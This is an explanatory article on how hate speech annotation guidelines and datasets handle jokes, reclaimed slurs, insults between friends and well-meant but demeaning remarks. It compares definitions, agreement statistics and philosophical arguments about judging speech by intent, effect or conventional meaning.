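# Hate speech annotation: how guidelines treat jokes, in-group speech and the recipient's view

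## Hate speech labels and the cases that are hard to label

Hate speech annotators read texts, mostly social media posts, and record whether each one is hate speech. They are normally not part of the exchange they read. Companies and researchers use their labels to train and test software that finds hateful posts. Many posts are easy to label. For example, a call to kill the followers of a religion is hate speech by any definition. The hard cases are jokes, slurs that members of a group use among themselves, insults between friends, and remarks that hurt someone even though the speaker meant well.

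No single definition governs the work. The makers of *MexHat* (2026), a dataset of Mexican Spanish video clips, gave their annotators the United Nations' wording. It covers any communication that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of their religion, ethnicity, gender or another part of their identity. *To Jev or Not?* (2026), a test of moderation models, paraphrases the definitions behind three other datasets, and they differ on exactly the points that make jokes and slurs hard:

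- Under the codebook for the dataset known as Dynamic, hate is intentional expression, though the codebook concedes that intent is hard to infer. Men, white people and heterosexuals are out of scope as targets.
- For the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, hate speech expresses hatred toward a group or uses language intended to demean its members. Annotators have to read words in context, including everyday in-group usage.
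- For HateCheck, hate speech is abuse of a protected group, or of a person for belonging to one. Intent does not come into it.

### How a dataset comes about

*On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Bhandari, 2023) lists seven decisions in building a dataset: how to define hate, where to get texts, which labels to allow, what to write in the guideline, how to organise the labelling, whom to hire, and how to combine several annotators' answers into one label. A recent Persian dataset illustrates most of them.

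In *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) started with an archive of about 47 million Persian tweets from 2013 to 2022. They removed retweets, duplicates and very short posts, which left 29 million, and sampled 1,000 tweets from each year. They chose half of each year's sample at random. For the other half, they ran an existing hate classifier over the archive and took 50 tweets from each tenth of its scoring range, so that annotators would see clear hate and borderline material as well as everyday conversation.

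The second half was necessary because hate is rare. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had annotators label 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022 and estimated that 0.29% were hateful on average across eight languages. Annotators given a purely random sample therefore have to read a great many posts to find very little hate. Many dataset makers search for keywords instead. *The Unseen Targets of Hate* (2024), a systematic review, found 170 datasets with a stated collection procedure; 34% relied at least partly on random sampling and 31% on a list of terms. Bokaei and colleagues avoided such a list because it collects too many posts with certain words and misses hostile posts that contain none of them.

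The annotation guideline for ParsHate, the written instructions and definitions that annotators apply, runs to about five pages. It defines hate as content that expresses or encourages hostility toward people because of an identity category, including negative stereotyping and humiliation. Three annotators, all women between 25 and 35 with graduate degrees, labelled all 10,000 tweets independently after a trial on 250. Their majority vote set the gold label, the single answer that the dataset records for each tweet. The team discussed the cases that the vote did not settle, which were about 6% of the openly hateful tweets and 16% of those whose hostility was implicit, carried by sarcasm or allusion. The final label was "hate" for 31% of the tweets.

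Finally, Bokaei and colleagues trained models on 80% of the tweets and tested them on the remaining 20%. Their best model, a version of Llama 3, reached a macro-F1 of 79. This score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a model finds more of the posts in each class and wrongly includes fewer others. OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 scored 68 without training on these tweets. The Llama 3 model scored 84 on explicit hate but only about 4 on implicit hate.

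These scores measure how closely a model's answers match the gold labels. If the guideline mishandles jokes, a model that makes the same mistake scores well.

According to *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026), annotators for the Measuring Hate Speech corpus answer ten graded questions about each comment in addition to making a yes/no judgment. Their answers are used to place comments on a scale from strong counterspeech to genocidal hate, with a correction for annotators who are harsher than others.

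### Measuring agreement

The usual check on the labels is inter-annotator agreement. Simply counting how often two people give the same answer is a bad way to measure it for hate speech.

Suppose two annotators read the same 100 posts. Each marks 10 as hateful, but only 5 of their marks fall on the same posts. They also pass over 85 posts together, so they agree on 90 out of 100. That sounds good until one asks what chance would have produced. If each had scattered 10 marks at random, both would mark a given post with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and both would pass over it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Expected agreement is the sum, 0.82. Cohen's kappa, in the form given by *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the annotators achieved:

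κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

If each annotator instead marks 50 posts as hateful, with 45 in common, they still agree on 90 posts out of 100, but expected agreement is only 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.80. Raw agreement is less informative when hateful posts are rarer. On Tonneau and colleagues' day of tweets, an annotator who never answered "hateful" would match a colleague who labeled every tweet correctly about 99.7% of the time, with a kappa of zero.

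Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, two measures related to kappa, are very common in this field. Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to three or more annotators. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it can handle missing answers, as James (2026) explains in *Counting on Consensus*. On all three measures, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. ParsHate's Fleiss' kappa was 0.69 for hate and 0.51 for whether the hate was implicit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives 0.6 as a common threshold for acceptable agreement and 0.8 for strong agreement, but James points out that such cut-offs are not generally accepted and that kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when one label dominates.

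James's more important warning is that agreement between annotators shows only that they are consistent. Three annotators told to mark every post that contains a slur would agree almost perfectly, but their labels would not show which posts were hateful.

Low agreement is not always a failure. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive from descriptive annotation. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply one stated rule and set their own views aside. A platform needs this kind if it wants a model to enforce its policy. In descriptive annotation, annotators report their own views, and the differences between them are part of the data. This is the kind a researcher needs to find out what different people consider hateful.

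When annotators disagree under a prescriptive scheme, either somebody misapplied the guideline or it has a gap, and the dataset's makers should find out which. Under a descriptive scheme, annotators may disagree because their beliefs differ, and taking a majority vote discards some of the beliefs they were asked for. Röttger and colleagues confirmed in a small experiment that a detailed rule increases agreement, but they add that no guideline covers every post and that annotators use personal judgment in the gaps.

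ParsHate describes itself as prescriptive. Bhandari classified 22 existing public datasets and judged 18 to be prescriptive, seven of them only moderately so. But Röttger and colleagues argue that most dataset makers never chose between applying one rule and surveying opinion, and ended up with labels that do neither.

### Four questions in one word

A prescriptive guideline has to fix what "hateful" means, and the word covers at least four separate questions.

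- What did the speaker mean to do?
- What do the words convey?
- How did the recipient, the person addressed, take them?
- How would other members of the target group, the group that the text names or mocks, take them?

The division builds on *Accounting for Offensive Speech as a Practice of Resistance* (2022), in which Díaz, Amironesei and colleagues argue that offence depends on the relations between a message's author, its recipient, anyone else who sees it, and its target. The distinctions don't matter in clear cases, such as when a stranger sends someone a slur and a threat, because all four answers agree. In hard cases the answers differ, and two careful annotators who agree on the facts can give opposite labels because they answered different questions.

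*The Unappreciated Role of Intent in Algorithmic Moderation of Social Media Content* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2024) describes intent as a state of mind, not a feature of content, so annotators have to infer it from evidence. Of the 42 English-language datasets in that review, 20 mention intent in the annotators' instructions or definitions. By the review's tabulation, 12 of those 20 supply neither the surrounding conversation nor any details about the author or the post, which leaves annotators to consider intent with little more than the text to go on. It can also be unclear whose intent counts, since the person who shares a post may have a different purpose from the person who wrote it.

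The recipient's reaction is usually missing too. Any reply may be absent from the dataset, and outsiders are poor at guessing the reaction. Bhandari cites a study of cyberbullying in which third-party annotators were less likely than the people who wrote the posts to pick up implicit references to bullying. An annotator who belongs to the target group can speak for only one of its members because, as Díaz and colleagues stress, the members of a social group don't all think alike.

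A post can be hostile without containing a hostile word. One tweet in ParsHate asks some clerics what colour of rope they would like, and only a reader who recognises the allusion to hanging will see a call for execution. The ParsHate annotators agreed least on hostility of this kind, which depends on a cultural or historical reference (kappa 0.43).

Annotators who are given a descriptive prompt such as "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" report their own reaction. That reaction is not an answer to any of the four questions, and it is at best indirect evidence about the speaker, the recipient or the group.

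### Four test messages

Four messages pull the questions apart in different ways.

- Message A: a man posts a joke about women drivers in a public forum.
- Message B: a gay man greets a gay friend with a reclaimed slur, that is, a slur used without contempt by members of the group it names.
- Message C: two friends of different ethnicity trade ethnic insults in a private chat, and both say they enjoy it.
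- Message D: a speaker makes a kindly meant remark that members of the group it describes find demeaning.

The man who posted Message A may only want a laugh, but the joke works only because it repeats a stereotype about women. A forum also has no single recipient, and its audience is not the same as the target group. Laughing replies are weak evidence of how women take the joke when nobody knows how many of the people laughing are women. The label also depends on the definition used. If the joke were about male drivers, it would be out of scope under the Dynamic codebook, however nasty it was, but HateCheck's definition could still cover it if men count as a protected group and the joke counts as abuse.

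In message B, the speaker and recipient share an understanding of the word that differs from what it ordinarily conveys. Other gay men might or might not see it the same way. Díaz and colleagues, writing about the mock insults that drag queens exchange, note that some members of the community don't take part and that a newcomer may mistake the insults for malice. A stranger who has only the text is even less able to judge. Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues (2026), in *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*, collected 4,983 posts containing LGBTQ+ terms, many of them slurs, and had five annotators per post say whether the terms were reclaimed. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.60 for Italian, 0.30 for Spanish and 0.16 for English, the last not far above chance. The organisers suspect that reclamation was easier to recognise in Italian, where some slurs appeared in the test posts only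 in reclaimed use.

In message C, two friends insult each other's ethnic group for fun and both report enjoying it, but the other members of the two groups are not in the chat and will never see it. Díaz and colleagues deny that consent between speaker and recipient is enough. Their counter-example is a pair of homophobes who bond over anti-gay slurs. They add that an antisemitic message can do harm in private even if the recipient takes no offence, because it asserts that some people are worth less than others. Message C differs somewhat because each friend belongs to the group that the other insults, so each group has one member present who consents. The main question is whether that consent counts for anything beyond the chat. The consent is also uncertain, because even an annotator with the whole conversation would have only the friends' word that they enjoy it, and people do play along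 with games they dislike.

In message D, by contrast, the intent is good and the group's reaction is bad. An example is a stranger telling a wheelchair user how inspiring it is to see them out shopping. The recipient might be hurt or pleased, or might be a third person who notices nothing wrong. Under the Dynamic codebook, hate has to be intentional, so the remark is not hate. Under the United Nations' wording, somebody could at least argue that it is discriminatory language. In practice, the remark may never reach an annotator, because it contains no words that a keyword search would catch.

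Messages B and C also show that "in-group" has two senses, which are easy to confuse. It can mean belonging to the target group or to a circle of friends. The men in message B share both. The friends in message C share only the circle, since each insults a group that he or she doesn't belong to. The same is true of the homophobes in Díaz and colleagues' example. Two gay strangers who use the slur with each other online share only the target group. It is safer to use "in-group speaker" only for someone who belongs to the target group, and "friend" for someone in the circle.

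A guideline that doesn't distinguish the two senses of "in-group" leaves annotators to decide which one applies. The Measuring Hate Speech definition, as *To Jev or Not?* paraphrases it, makes allowance for "everyday in-group usage". This allowance covers Message B in either sense, but it covers Message C only if "in-group" includes friends.

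## What annotation guidelines say about intent, jokes and reclaimed slurs

Of the 42 English-language datasets that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 20 mention intent, but most of those give annotators no context for judging it. Fifteen of the 42 provide some context, and 14 have annotators identify the person or group under attack. Only three datasets do all of these things.

Two of those three datasets are about cyberbullying and one is about abusive language on Reddit, so none was built for hate speech as such. Among the English datasets in the review's table that were collected for hate speech or online hate, six mention intent and seven others give annotators context beyond the post, but none does both.

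Sometimes the post alone is enough to judge intent. Wang and colleagues give the example of someone who threatens to kill a housemate for leaving the dishes again, which no human reader takes literally. But Message B, out of context, is a greeting with a slur in it, and a friend or a bully could type the same words. An annotator can only choose between them by assuming who usually writes such things. If two annotators make different assumptions, they disagree even though both have followed the guideline.

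In *Towards a Comprehensive Taxonomy and Large-Scale Annotated Corpus for Online Slur Usage*, Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2020) took 100 comments that annotators had labelled derogatory, all from a Reddit forum that describes itself as a parody for trans people, and labelled them again with the author's history and the whole thread in view. Forty-four of the labels changed. The forum is an extreme case, and the check could only reveal labels that were too harsh, because it included only comments already labelled derogatory.

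The word "intent" is also ambiguous. Wang and colleagues point out that lawyers prove intent by showing either purpose (the person wanted the result) or knowledge (the person knew the result was likely and didn't care). The man who posted message A, the joke about women drivers, wanted a laugh. If "intended" means purpose, he may not have intended to demean women, but if it includes knowledge, he probably did, since he could hardly have missed what the joke is about. The definitions below use words like "intended" and "deliberate" without specifying which meaning applies.

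A larger survey suggests that a few definitions have had a wide influence. In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) examined 135 datasets in 36 languages. They found no reported definition of hate speech for 23 of them (17%), while 71 had adopted someone else's definition and 41 had their own. Of the available definitions, 36% referred to intent and 60% specified the basis for the hate, such as religion or ethnicity. The 36% is not directly comparable with the 20 out of 42 above, because Wang and colleagues also counted mentions of intent in the instructions.

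### Definitions that depend on intent

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, define hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a group or is "intended to be derogatory, to humiliate, or to insult" its members. Either condition is enough, so a tweet that expresses hatred qualifies whatever its author intended.

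Their crowd workers sorted tweets into hate speech, offensive language and neither. They had the definition, a paragraph of explanation, and advice to think about the context in which words appear and not to treat any word, however offensive, as proof of hate speech. But according to Wang and colleagues' tabulation, the workers saw no context beyond the tweet itself, so they could only consider how a word was used within it.

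Every tweet in the sample contained a term from a lexicon of hate speech, but a majority of annotators called only 5% of the tweets hate speech, and 76% went into the "offensive" category. That middle category includes slurs between friends, quoted rap lyrics and plain sexist abuse. Davidson and colleagues noticed that their annotators tended to treat racist and homophobic slurs as hateful and sexist ones as merely offensive. Nothing in the definition supports that distinction, so it seems to have come from the annotators themselves.

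De Gibert, Perez and colleagues (2018) set a stricter test in *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum*. Their annotators labelled 10,568 sentences from Stormfront, a white nationalist website. A sentence counts as hate only if it is a "deliberate attack", is aimed at a specific group, and is motivated by some aspect of that group's identity.

De Gibert and colleagues did not let annotators assume that a post was hateful just because it appeared on Stormfront. A user who asks where to download Nazi speeches and music has attacked nobody, so the label is "no hate". A post whose writer says he has long hated a certain Black comedian gets the same label. De Gibert and colleagues think it safe to assume that the comedian's skin colour is the reason, but the post attacks one man, not a group.

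In De Gibert and colleagues' best example, one sentence describes two Black men holding hands and uses a slur for gay men. They say the sentence is probably offensive on its own but can't be called a deliberate attack. Two sentences later the writer is pleased that the men won't have children, and the post as a whole is clearly hateful. The researchers created a separate label for sentences like these, which are hateful only in combination. Annotators always saw the complete post and could call up earlier posts in the thread. They checked earlier posts for 23% of the sentences they labelled as hate and 8% of those they labelled as "no hate", usually because they didn't know a slang term or couldn't tell whom a remark was about. Agreement on the final guideline was respectable, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.63.

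*Introducing the Gab Hate Corpus* describes 27,665 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right, each labelled by at least three annotators. The guideline, as Wang and colleagues quote it, covers language that "intends to attack the dignity of a group of people" by inciting violence or hatred, including through "rhetorical devices and contextual references". Because "language" is the subject of "intends", annotators can look for intent in the words. They may have little choice, since the corpus is one of the 12 datasets in the review that mention intent but supply no context. The missing context also makes contextual references harder to spot.

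Waseem and Hovy's 2016 Twitter dataset instead uses a checklist of things to look for in the text. A tweet qualifies if, for instance, it uses a racist or sexist slur or negatively stereotypes a minority. Wang and colleagues report no mention of intent in the instructions. Annotators therefore don't have to guess at intent, but a slur counts the same way whoever uses it. The dataset also covers only racism and sexism, so an anti-gay slur can fall outside it.

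### Three ways to treat a joke

None of these definitions mentions jokes. Where a guideline does have a rule, the rules conflict.

One view is that language that attacks or diminishes a group is hate speech even when it uses humour. Fortuna and Nunes take this view in their 2018 survey of hate speech detection. They compared definitions from platforms, codes of conduct and a scientific paper, found that humour often had a special status, and expressly included it in their own definition.

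Fillies, Peikert and Paschke (2023), in *Hateful Messages*, go further and give this kind of humour its own label. They collected 88,395 messages from a public chat room on Discord, a platform popular with young people, and sorted them into nine classes. One class, "Disguise as Irony", is for messages that present a negative statement as irony and play it down as humour. Their example is someone who says that in their next life they'll live on welfare and take it easy. An annotator who uses this label again has to judge intent, by deciding that the joke is a cover for real hostility.

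Only 181 messages got the label, about 3% of the hateful ones. It is unclear whether such jokes were rare in the chat room or annotators missed them. The five annotators were computer science students aged 21 to 58, four of whom spoke German natively and one Albanian. They were reading the English slang of a group whose average stated age was under 20. They divided the messages among themselves and discussed only the uncertain ones. Fillies and colleagues report no agreement score and concede that the scheme could be improved.

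*Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026) used nearly the opposite rule. Its coders were told that an explicit statement of hate towards a person or group is hateful "unless clearly used in a non-literal or ironic manner". This exception covers only explicit statements of hate. The same guideline says demeaning language is "typically" hateful and slurs are "often indicative" of hate, with no exception for jokes. As worded, it excuses a heavily sarcastic "I hate men" more readily than a joke about how stupid men are, which seems odd. The coders may well have applied the exception more generously than the wording suggests.

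People can also be hostile for amusement. Singhal and Joshi (2026), in *When Words Wear Masks*, started with 3,296 hateful posts from Twitter and had three trained annotators label each one for the speaker's intent and for the harm the post might do. One of the seven intents is "Derisive Trolling", which means deliberate provocation for amusement or disruption, using, for example, mockery and sarcasm. It applies to 383 posts. Agreement between annotators was high for this field, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.74 for intent and 0.79 for harm.

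Some of that agreement probably comes from annotators not having to answer the hardest question, which is whether a joke is hateful at all. Every post in the dataset was already hateful, so they only had to decide what kind of hate it was. Singhal and Joshi say they want to help moderators tell malicious threats from ignorant remarks, but none of their seven intents is ignorance. An annotator who thought a speaker meant well would have no suitable category for the post.

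### Slurs inside the group and insults between friends

Davidson and colleagues dealt with reclaimed slurs early on. Their definition of hate speech leaves out some offensive language, such as that of African Americans who use a variant of the n-word in everyday conversation, people who quote rap lyrics, and teenagers who casually use homophobic slurs while playing video games.

The three examples have little in common. The first speakers belong to the group that the word names. Someone quoting a lyric is repeating another person's words. The teenagers are mostly using a word for a group they don't belong to, and might be excused because they don't mean it about gay people. That excuse is disputable, and a gay teenager in the same game might not accept it. But Davidson and colleagues class all three as language that is offensive in a "qualitatively different manner" from hate speech. They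 do not report whether the examples were in the paragraph that annotators read.

Kurrek and colleagues have the most explicit rule. They collected 39,811 Reddit comments containing one of three slurs (for gay men, Black people and trans people) and sorted them into four kinds:

- derogatory uses, which convey contempt for a person or group;
- appropriative uses, in which members of the target group use the word for a purpose of their own and it loses its derogatory force;
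- other non-derogatory uses, such as quoting a slur, discussing it or objecting to it;
- homonyms, such as a short form of "transmission" that car enthusiasts use.

A speaker must belong to the group for a slur to be labeled appropriative, but membership alone is not enough. "Self-deprecation" is a subcategory of derogatory use, so when a gay man uses the slur to run himself down, that use can still be labeled derogatory. When a comment contains several slurs, the most derogatory use generally decides the label.

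The rule is clear, but annotators found it very hard to apply. Kurrek and colleagues picked 20 annotators from 412 applicants for a spread of ethnicity, gender and sexuality, trained them over two days, and paired them so that partners differed as much as possible. Overall agreement was reasonable (a Cohen's kappa of 0.60). But only 553 comments ended up with the appropriative label, and the two annotators had disagreed on 68% of them, compared with 9% of derogatory comments. Part of this gap would be expected for any rare label, but the definition also depends on who the speaker is. Annotators often can't tell that from a single comment, even with more training.

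If the friends in message C use slurs, no category in the taxonomy fits. Neither friend can be reclaiming the word, because neither belongs to the group it names. They aren't quoting or discussing it either. The "derogatory" category requires contempt, and they say they feel none. The other guidelines have no rule for friends either. The closest is a remark about gamers by Davidson and colleagues, who don't say whether the gamers know each other or whether anyone minds.

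### Asking separate questions

Much of this trouble comes from combining several judgments in one label. Wang and colleagues recommend asking annotators separately whether a text contains abusive language, whether there is identifiable intent behind it, and who started it and against whom. They also expect a drawback, since more context gives annotators more to interpret differently.

Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, in *Social Bias Frames* (2020), built a dataset of 44,671 posts in roughly this way, with three annotators for each post. Nearly a third of the posts come from three Reddit forums for dark, mean or offensive jokes. The table gives the main questions in paraphrase, and the last column shows the share of annotators' answers that were positive.

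| Question | Answers offered | Raw agreement | Krippendorff's alpha | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could the post be offensive to anyone? | yes, maybe, no | 76% | 0.51 | 44.8% |
| Was the post meant to offend? | yes definitely, yes probably, no probably not, no definitely not | 75% | 0.46 | 43.4% |
| Does it contain or allude to sexual content? | yes, maybe, no | 94% | 0.62 | 7.9% |
| Does it insult a group, or only an individual? | group, individual | 74% | 0.48 | 50.9% |
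| Does the author sound like a member of the group? | yes, maybe, no | 94% | 0.17 | 4.6% |

Annotators who saw a group in the post also named it and wrote down the stereotype the post relied on. They agreed on the exact group 80% of the time (alpha 0.50).

One of Sap and colleagues' examples shows the advantage of asking separate questions. Someone jokes about being unable to pronounce the names of Korean artists. Annotators answered that the post is offensive, that it was not meant to offend, and that it implies Koreans have weird names. A single hate label could not record both the good intent and the stereotype.

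However, the intent question is slanted. The help text below it lists the kinds of content that count as meant to offend, starting with "offensive jokes". Annotators who follow this hint will take an offensive joke as evidence of bad intent, when many people would take it as evidence of the opposite. This may be one reason the shares for "offensive" and "meant to offend" are so close, at 44.8% and 43.4%. Another is that Sap and colleagues deliberately collected posts from places where people set out to offend.

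The question about the author's group is the weakest. Almost everybody answers "no", which is why raw agreement is 94% but alpha is only 0.17. Sap and colleagues tell annotators to guess, and offer as a clue that posts with a certain variant of the n-word usually have Black authors. The slur is thus treated as evidence that the speaker belongs to the group, and that membership might in turn excuse the slur. Someone outside the group could pass as a member by using that spelling.

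The order of the questions is also a problem. Annotators reach the questions about groups only if they have marked the post as possibly offensive. An annotator who recognises message B as a friendly greeting and marks it harmless never reaches the question of whether the speaker is gay. The dataset therefore has no record of in-group speech in the cases where every annotator understood it.

*Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022) lists five choices that a dataset maker should settle before writing an annotation guideline.

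1. Which groups count as targets?
2. Does it matter whether a group is dominant in society? A guideline can leave dominant groups out, treat them like any other, or include them only for serious cases such as calls for violence.
3. Does it matter who is speaking?
4. What in the text ties the abuse to the group? There has to be a stereotype, a slur or a mention of the group or one of its characteristics.
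5. What could the text lead to? Incitement to violence or hatred is the standard case, and a guideline can add discrimination or insult.

Khurana and colleagues discuss intent under their third heading. They suggest that speakers who attack their own group may be exempt, depending on their purpose. Reclaiming a slur to reject the contempt in it is not hate speech, but using it to justify that contempt is. They also consider the speaker's status. A sneer about female comedians may do little harm from someone with a handful of followers and real harm from an influential critic. Artists, though, might get more freedom.

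The fifth heading includes effect, but only potential effect. Nobody has to show that a text hurt or incited anyone, and Khurana and colleagues describe criminal law the same way. An annotator therefore predicts the harm from the text and whatever is known about the situation, and doesn't need to ask the recipient.

Khurana and colleagues then compared 20 English datasets with their list. Nearly all specify target groups, but none of the 20 definitions takes the speaker into account. Davidson and colleagues make an exception for African American speakers, but only in the discussion around their definition. Khurana and colleagues find the omission understandable because usually only the text is available, so they list no speaker characteristic as standard. But a guideline that leaves out the speaker can't contain a rule for reclaimed slurs, because reclaiming depends on who is speaking.

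### The four messages under each rule

The table below applies the rules to messages A to D. The entries are interpretations of the guidelines' wording, not labels from the datasets, and they assume the annotator knows the facts given. "Silent" means the guideline has no rule for the feature that makes the message hard to label. Message D is again the stranger's remark to the wheelchair user.

| Rule | A: joke about women drivers | B: reclaimed slur, gay friends | C: ethnic insults, friends | D: kind but demeaning remark |
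|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | Silent on jokes; hate if meant to insult | Not hate | Silent on friends; probably not hate | Not hate |
| de Gibert and colleagues | Silent on jokes; hate if a deliberate attack | Not hate | Silent on friends; not hate if no attack | Not hate |
| *Introducing the Gab Hate Corpus* | Silent on jokes; hate only if it incites hatred | Not hate | Silent on friends; probably not hate | Not hate |
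| Fortuna and Nunes | Hate if it diminishes women | Silent | Silent on friends; humour is no excuse | Possibly hate |
| Waseem and Hovy | Hate | Out of scope | Hate if the group is a minority | Out of scope |
| Fillies and colleagues | Hate if the humour hides hostility | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* | Probably hate | Silent; slurs often indicate hate | Silent; slurs often indicate hate | Not hate |
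| Kurrek and colleagues | Out of scope (no slur) | Appropriative | Silent | Out of scope (no slur) |
| Sap and colleagues | Offensive, meant to offend, out-group | Not meant to offend; in-group if asked | Offensive, not meant to offend, out-group | Offensive, not meant to offend, out-group |
| Khurana and colleagues | Hate if insult counts | Not hate if the speaker counts | Depends on the options chosen | Depends on the options chosen |

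Message B fares best because, once the facts are known, it is acceptable under every rule that depends on intent or on the speaker's group. The rules differ most on message A, and in several rows the answer depends on whether one thinks a man can joke about women drivers without meaning to insult women.

Nearly all the guidelines class message D as not hateful, as the Dynamic codebook did. Many people would agree and say that "hate" is the wrong word for clumsy kindness. Fortuna and Nunes's wording leaves more room to class it as hateful, because a remark can diminish a group even if the speaker doesn't mean it to.

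Sap and colleagues' form also lacks a question about how the recipient took the message, as do the other rules in the table. Messages C and D therefore get the same answers on the form: somebody could take offence, the speaker didn't mean any, and the speaker isn't a member of the group. Yet the recipient of message C is enjoying the exchange, while the wheelchair user in message D may be quietly insulted.

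## Arguments for judging by intent, by effect or by meaning

Whether a form like Sap and colleagues' needs a question about the recipient depends on what makes a message hateful. The main candidates are what the speaker meant, what the message does to people, and what the words mean in the surrounding culture.

### Intent

The case for intent is an argument about blame.

1. Calling a post hate speech accuses its author of something serious, and the author may lose an account or face a penalty.
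2. People deserve blame for what they meant to do or knowingly risked, but not for a stranger's misreading.
3. So a post is hate speech only if its author meant to attack the group or did not care whether the post did so.

The philosophical backing for this view comes from Jorge Garcia's 1996 essay "The Heart of Racism", which holds that racism consists of ill will toward people, or too little concern for them, because of their race. In *When is humour racist humour*, the philosopher Luvell Anderson (2015) turns this into a test for jokes, under which a joke about race is racist if the teller has one of those attitudes. The test rightly protects a historian who quotes a slur and the gay man in message B, since neither bears anyone ill will.

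Anderson rejects the test because it ignores the people the joke is about. Suppose a woman who has just moved from South Korea to the United States wants to fit in at her new job. The only jokes she knows are about Black people, which she heard on television at home, so she tells those. She means no harm, yet something is wrong with the jokes. Anderson expects that Garcia would accept that they are not racist. That answer is reasonable for deciding whether to blame her, but poor for deciding what her Black colleagues should have to listen to.

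The first premise is also weaker for annotation than for punishment, because labelling text in a dataset penalises nobody, and a platform can remove a post without deciding that its author is a bad person.

Another practical objection to judging by intent is that nobody can observe it, so speakers can always claim they were "only joking". People who call a joke sexist are often told they have no sense of humour, and Anderson suggests that such replies deny them credibility out of prejudice. Satire can also be used as an excuse. In a 2019 talk, *Navigating Racial Satire*, Anderson discussed defenders of the comedian Stephen Colbert who thought that recognising a performance as satire was enough to clear it of racism.

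A defender of intent can reply by lowering the standard from purpose to knowledge. *In-group Hate Speech* (Kotajärvi, 2024), a master's thesis on hostility among trans users of the website 4chan, adopts a version of this standard from the hate crime scholar Mark Walters. Under this standard, speakers need only mean to express the insult and know that it will probably demean someone.

*Contested Slurs* gives an example where the choice of standard matters. A woman praises the work ethic of "Orientals" and, when asked to avoid the word, says she knows people find it offensive but that she doesn't mean anything rude. She has no hostile purpose, but under the knowledge standard that probably wouldn't excuse her for using the word again. A guideline that adopts this standard should still let annotators answer "can't tell" when a post doesn't show what its author knew.

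### Effect on the recipient

The rival view is that the recipient's reaction should decide the label, since hate speech matters because it hurts people. The recipient also knows the relationship, the tone and recent events, and the annotator usually knows none of this. This rule separates message C, which both friends enjoy, from a message D that leaves the wheelchair user feeling belittled.

Recipients' reactions are unreliable because people can take offence at harmless speech and laugh off hostile speech. Kotajärvi describes a Reddit forum where trans people collect examples of a stale joke that equates gender identity with identifying as a helicopter. In one example, a man uses the joke to belittle non-binary people, and the forum's users find it funny that anyone still tells it. If their reaction determined the label, the joke would not count as hate speech. Kotajärvi thinks this would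 be a mistake, because an attempt to demean people is hostile even when it fails.

Judging a comment by its effect can also miss harm when people don't visibly react. Perspective, a moderation tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, defines a "toxic" comment as a rude or disrespectful one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Díaz and colleagues point out that people who meet disrespect every day may put up with more of it before they leave. Their staying is therefore weak evidence that the comment didn't hurt them.

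The recipient also can't speak for everyone else who reads the text. Díaz and colleagues distinguish a message's effects on the people in the exchange from its effects on members of the group who only witness it, but they do not conclude that bystanders' reactions should always take priority. A bystander who doesn't know how drag queens talk may take offence at a tweet that its sender and recipient both enjoy, and it is unclear how a platform should weigh that offence against their enjoyment.

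One option is to judge by the harm that a reasonable person would expect. Michael Philips, whose view Anderson sets out, calls an act racist if someone does it to harm a person because of their ethnic group, or if, whatever the intention, one can reasonably expect it to mistreat the person on that ground. A joke is racist if it is such an act, or if it is intended or likely to promote an atmosphere in which such acts become more common. The atmosphere clause takes account of the joke's effect on other readers, and because the test is reasonable expectation, nobody has to find out how a particular recipient felt.

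Richter Reed challenges Philips's view by imagining an island to which all the world's racists have been banished. They tell each other jokes about Mexicans, and nobody is left for them to mistreat. The jokes still seem racist, but on Philips's view they aren't. David Benatar has a possible answer, since he thinks being held in contempt harms people even if they never learn of it. Anderson is unsure whether members of a racial group have a claim on the good opinion of three friends from another group who share a joke about them that goes no further.

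That question is very close to the one about message C. Benatar's argument gives a reason to call the friends' insults harmful if real contempt lies behind them, but little reason if the friends think no worse of each other's groups.

Judging by expected instead of actual harm loses an advantage of the effect rule, which is that the recipient knows things the annotator doesn't. The annotator has to guess how someone would react, much as the intent rule requires guessing what the speaker meant. Guidelines that use expected harm should at least specify whose reaction annotators are to predict.

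### Meaning fixed by convention

In *Subjective Isms*, Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) argue that "isms" such as racism and sexism should be defined without guessing at the speaker's intent or the effect on the recipient.

1. Stereotypes belong to a culture. Researchers can catalogue a society's gender stereotypes, and people know them whether or not they believe them.
2. Offence belongs to a person. An American is more likely than a European to be offended by a burning American flag, and only the offended person knows how much it hurts.
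3. The presence of a stereotype is what makes a statement hateful.
4. So two annotators who take different amounts of offence have not disagreed about whether the statement is hateful.

Cercas Curry and colleagues argue against descriptive annotation, at least for hate speech. If annotators report their own views, someone who fails to notice sexism counts as much as someone who notices it. They would instead ask annotators whether a text refers to a stereotype about a group, and record offence under a separate label. They would also recruit people who have lived with the prejudice in question, because they doubt that any guideline can make up for lacking that experience.

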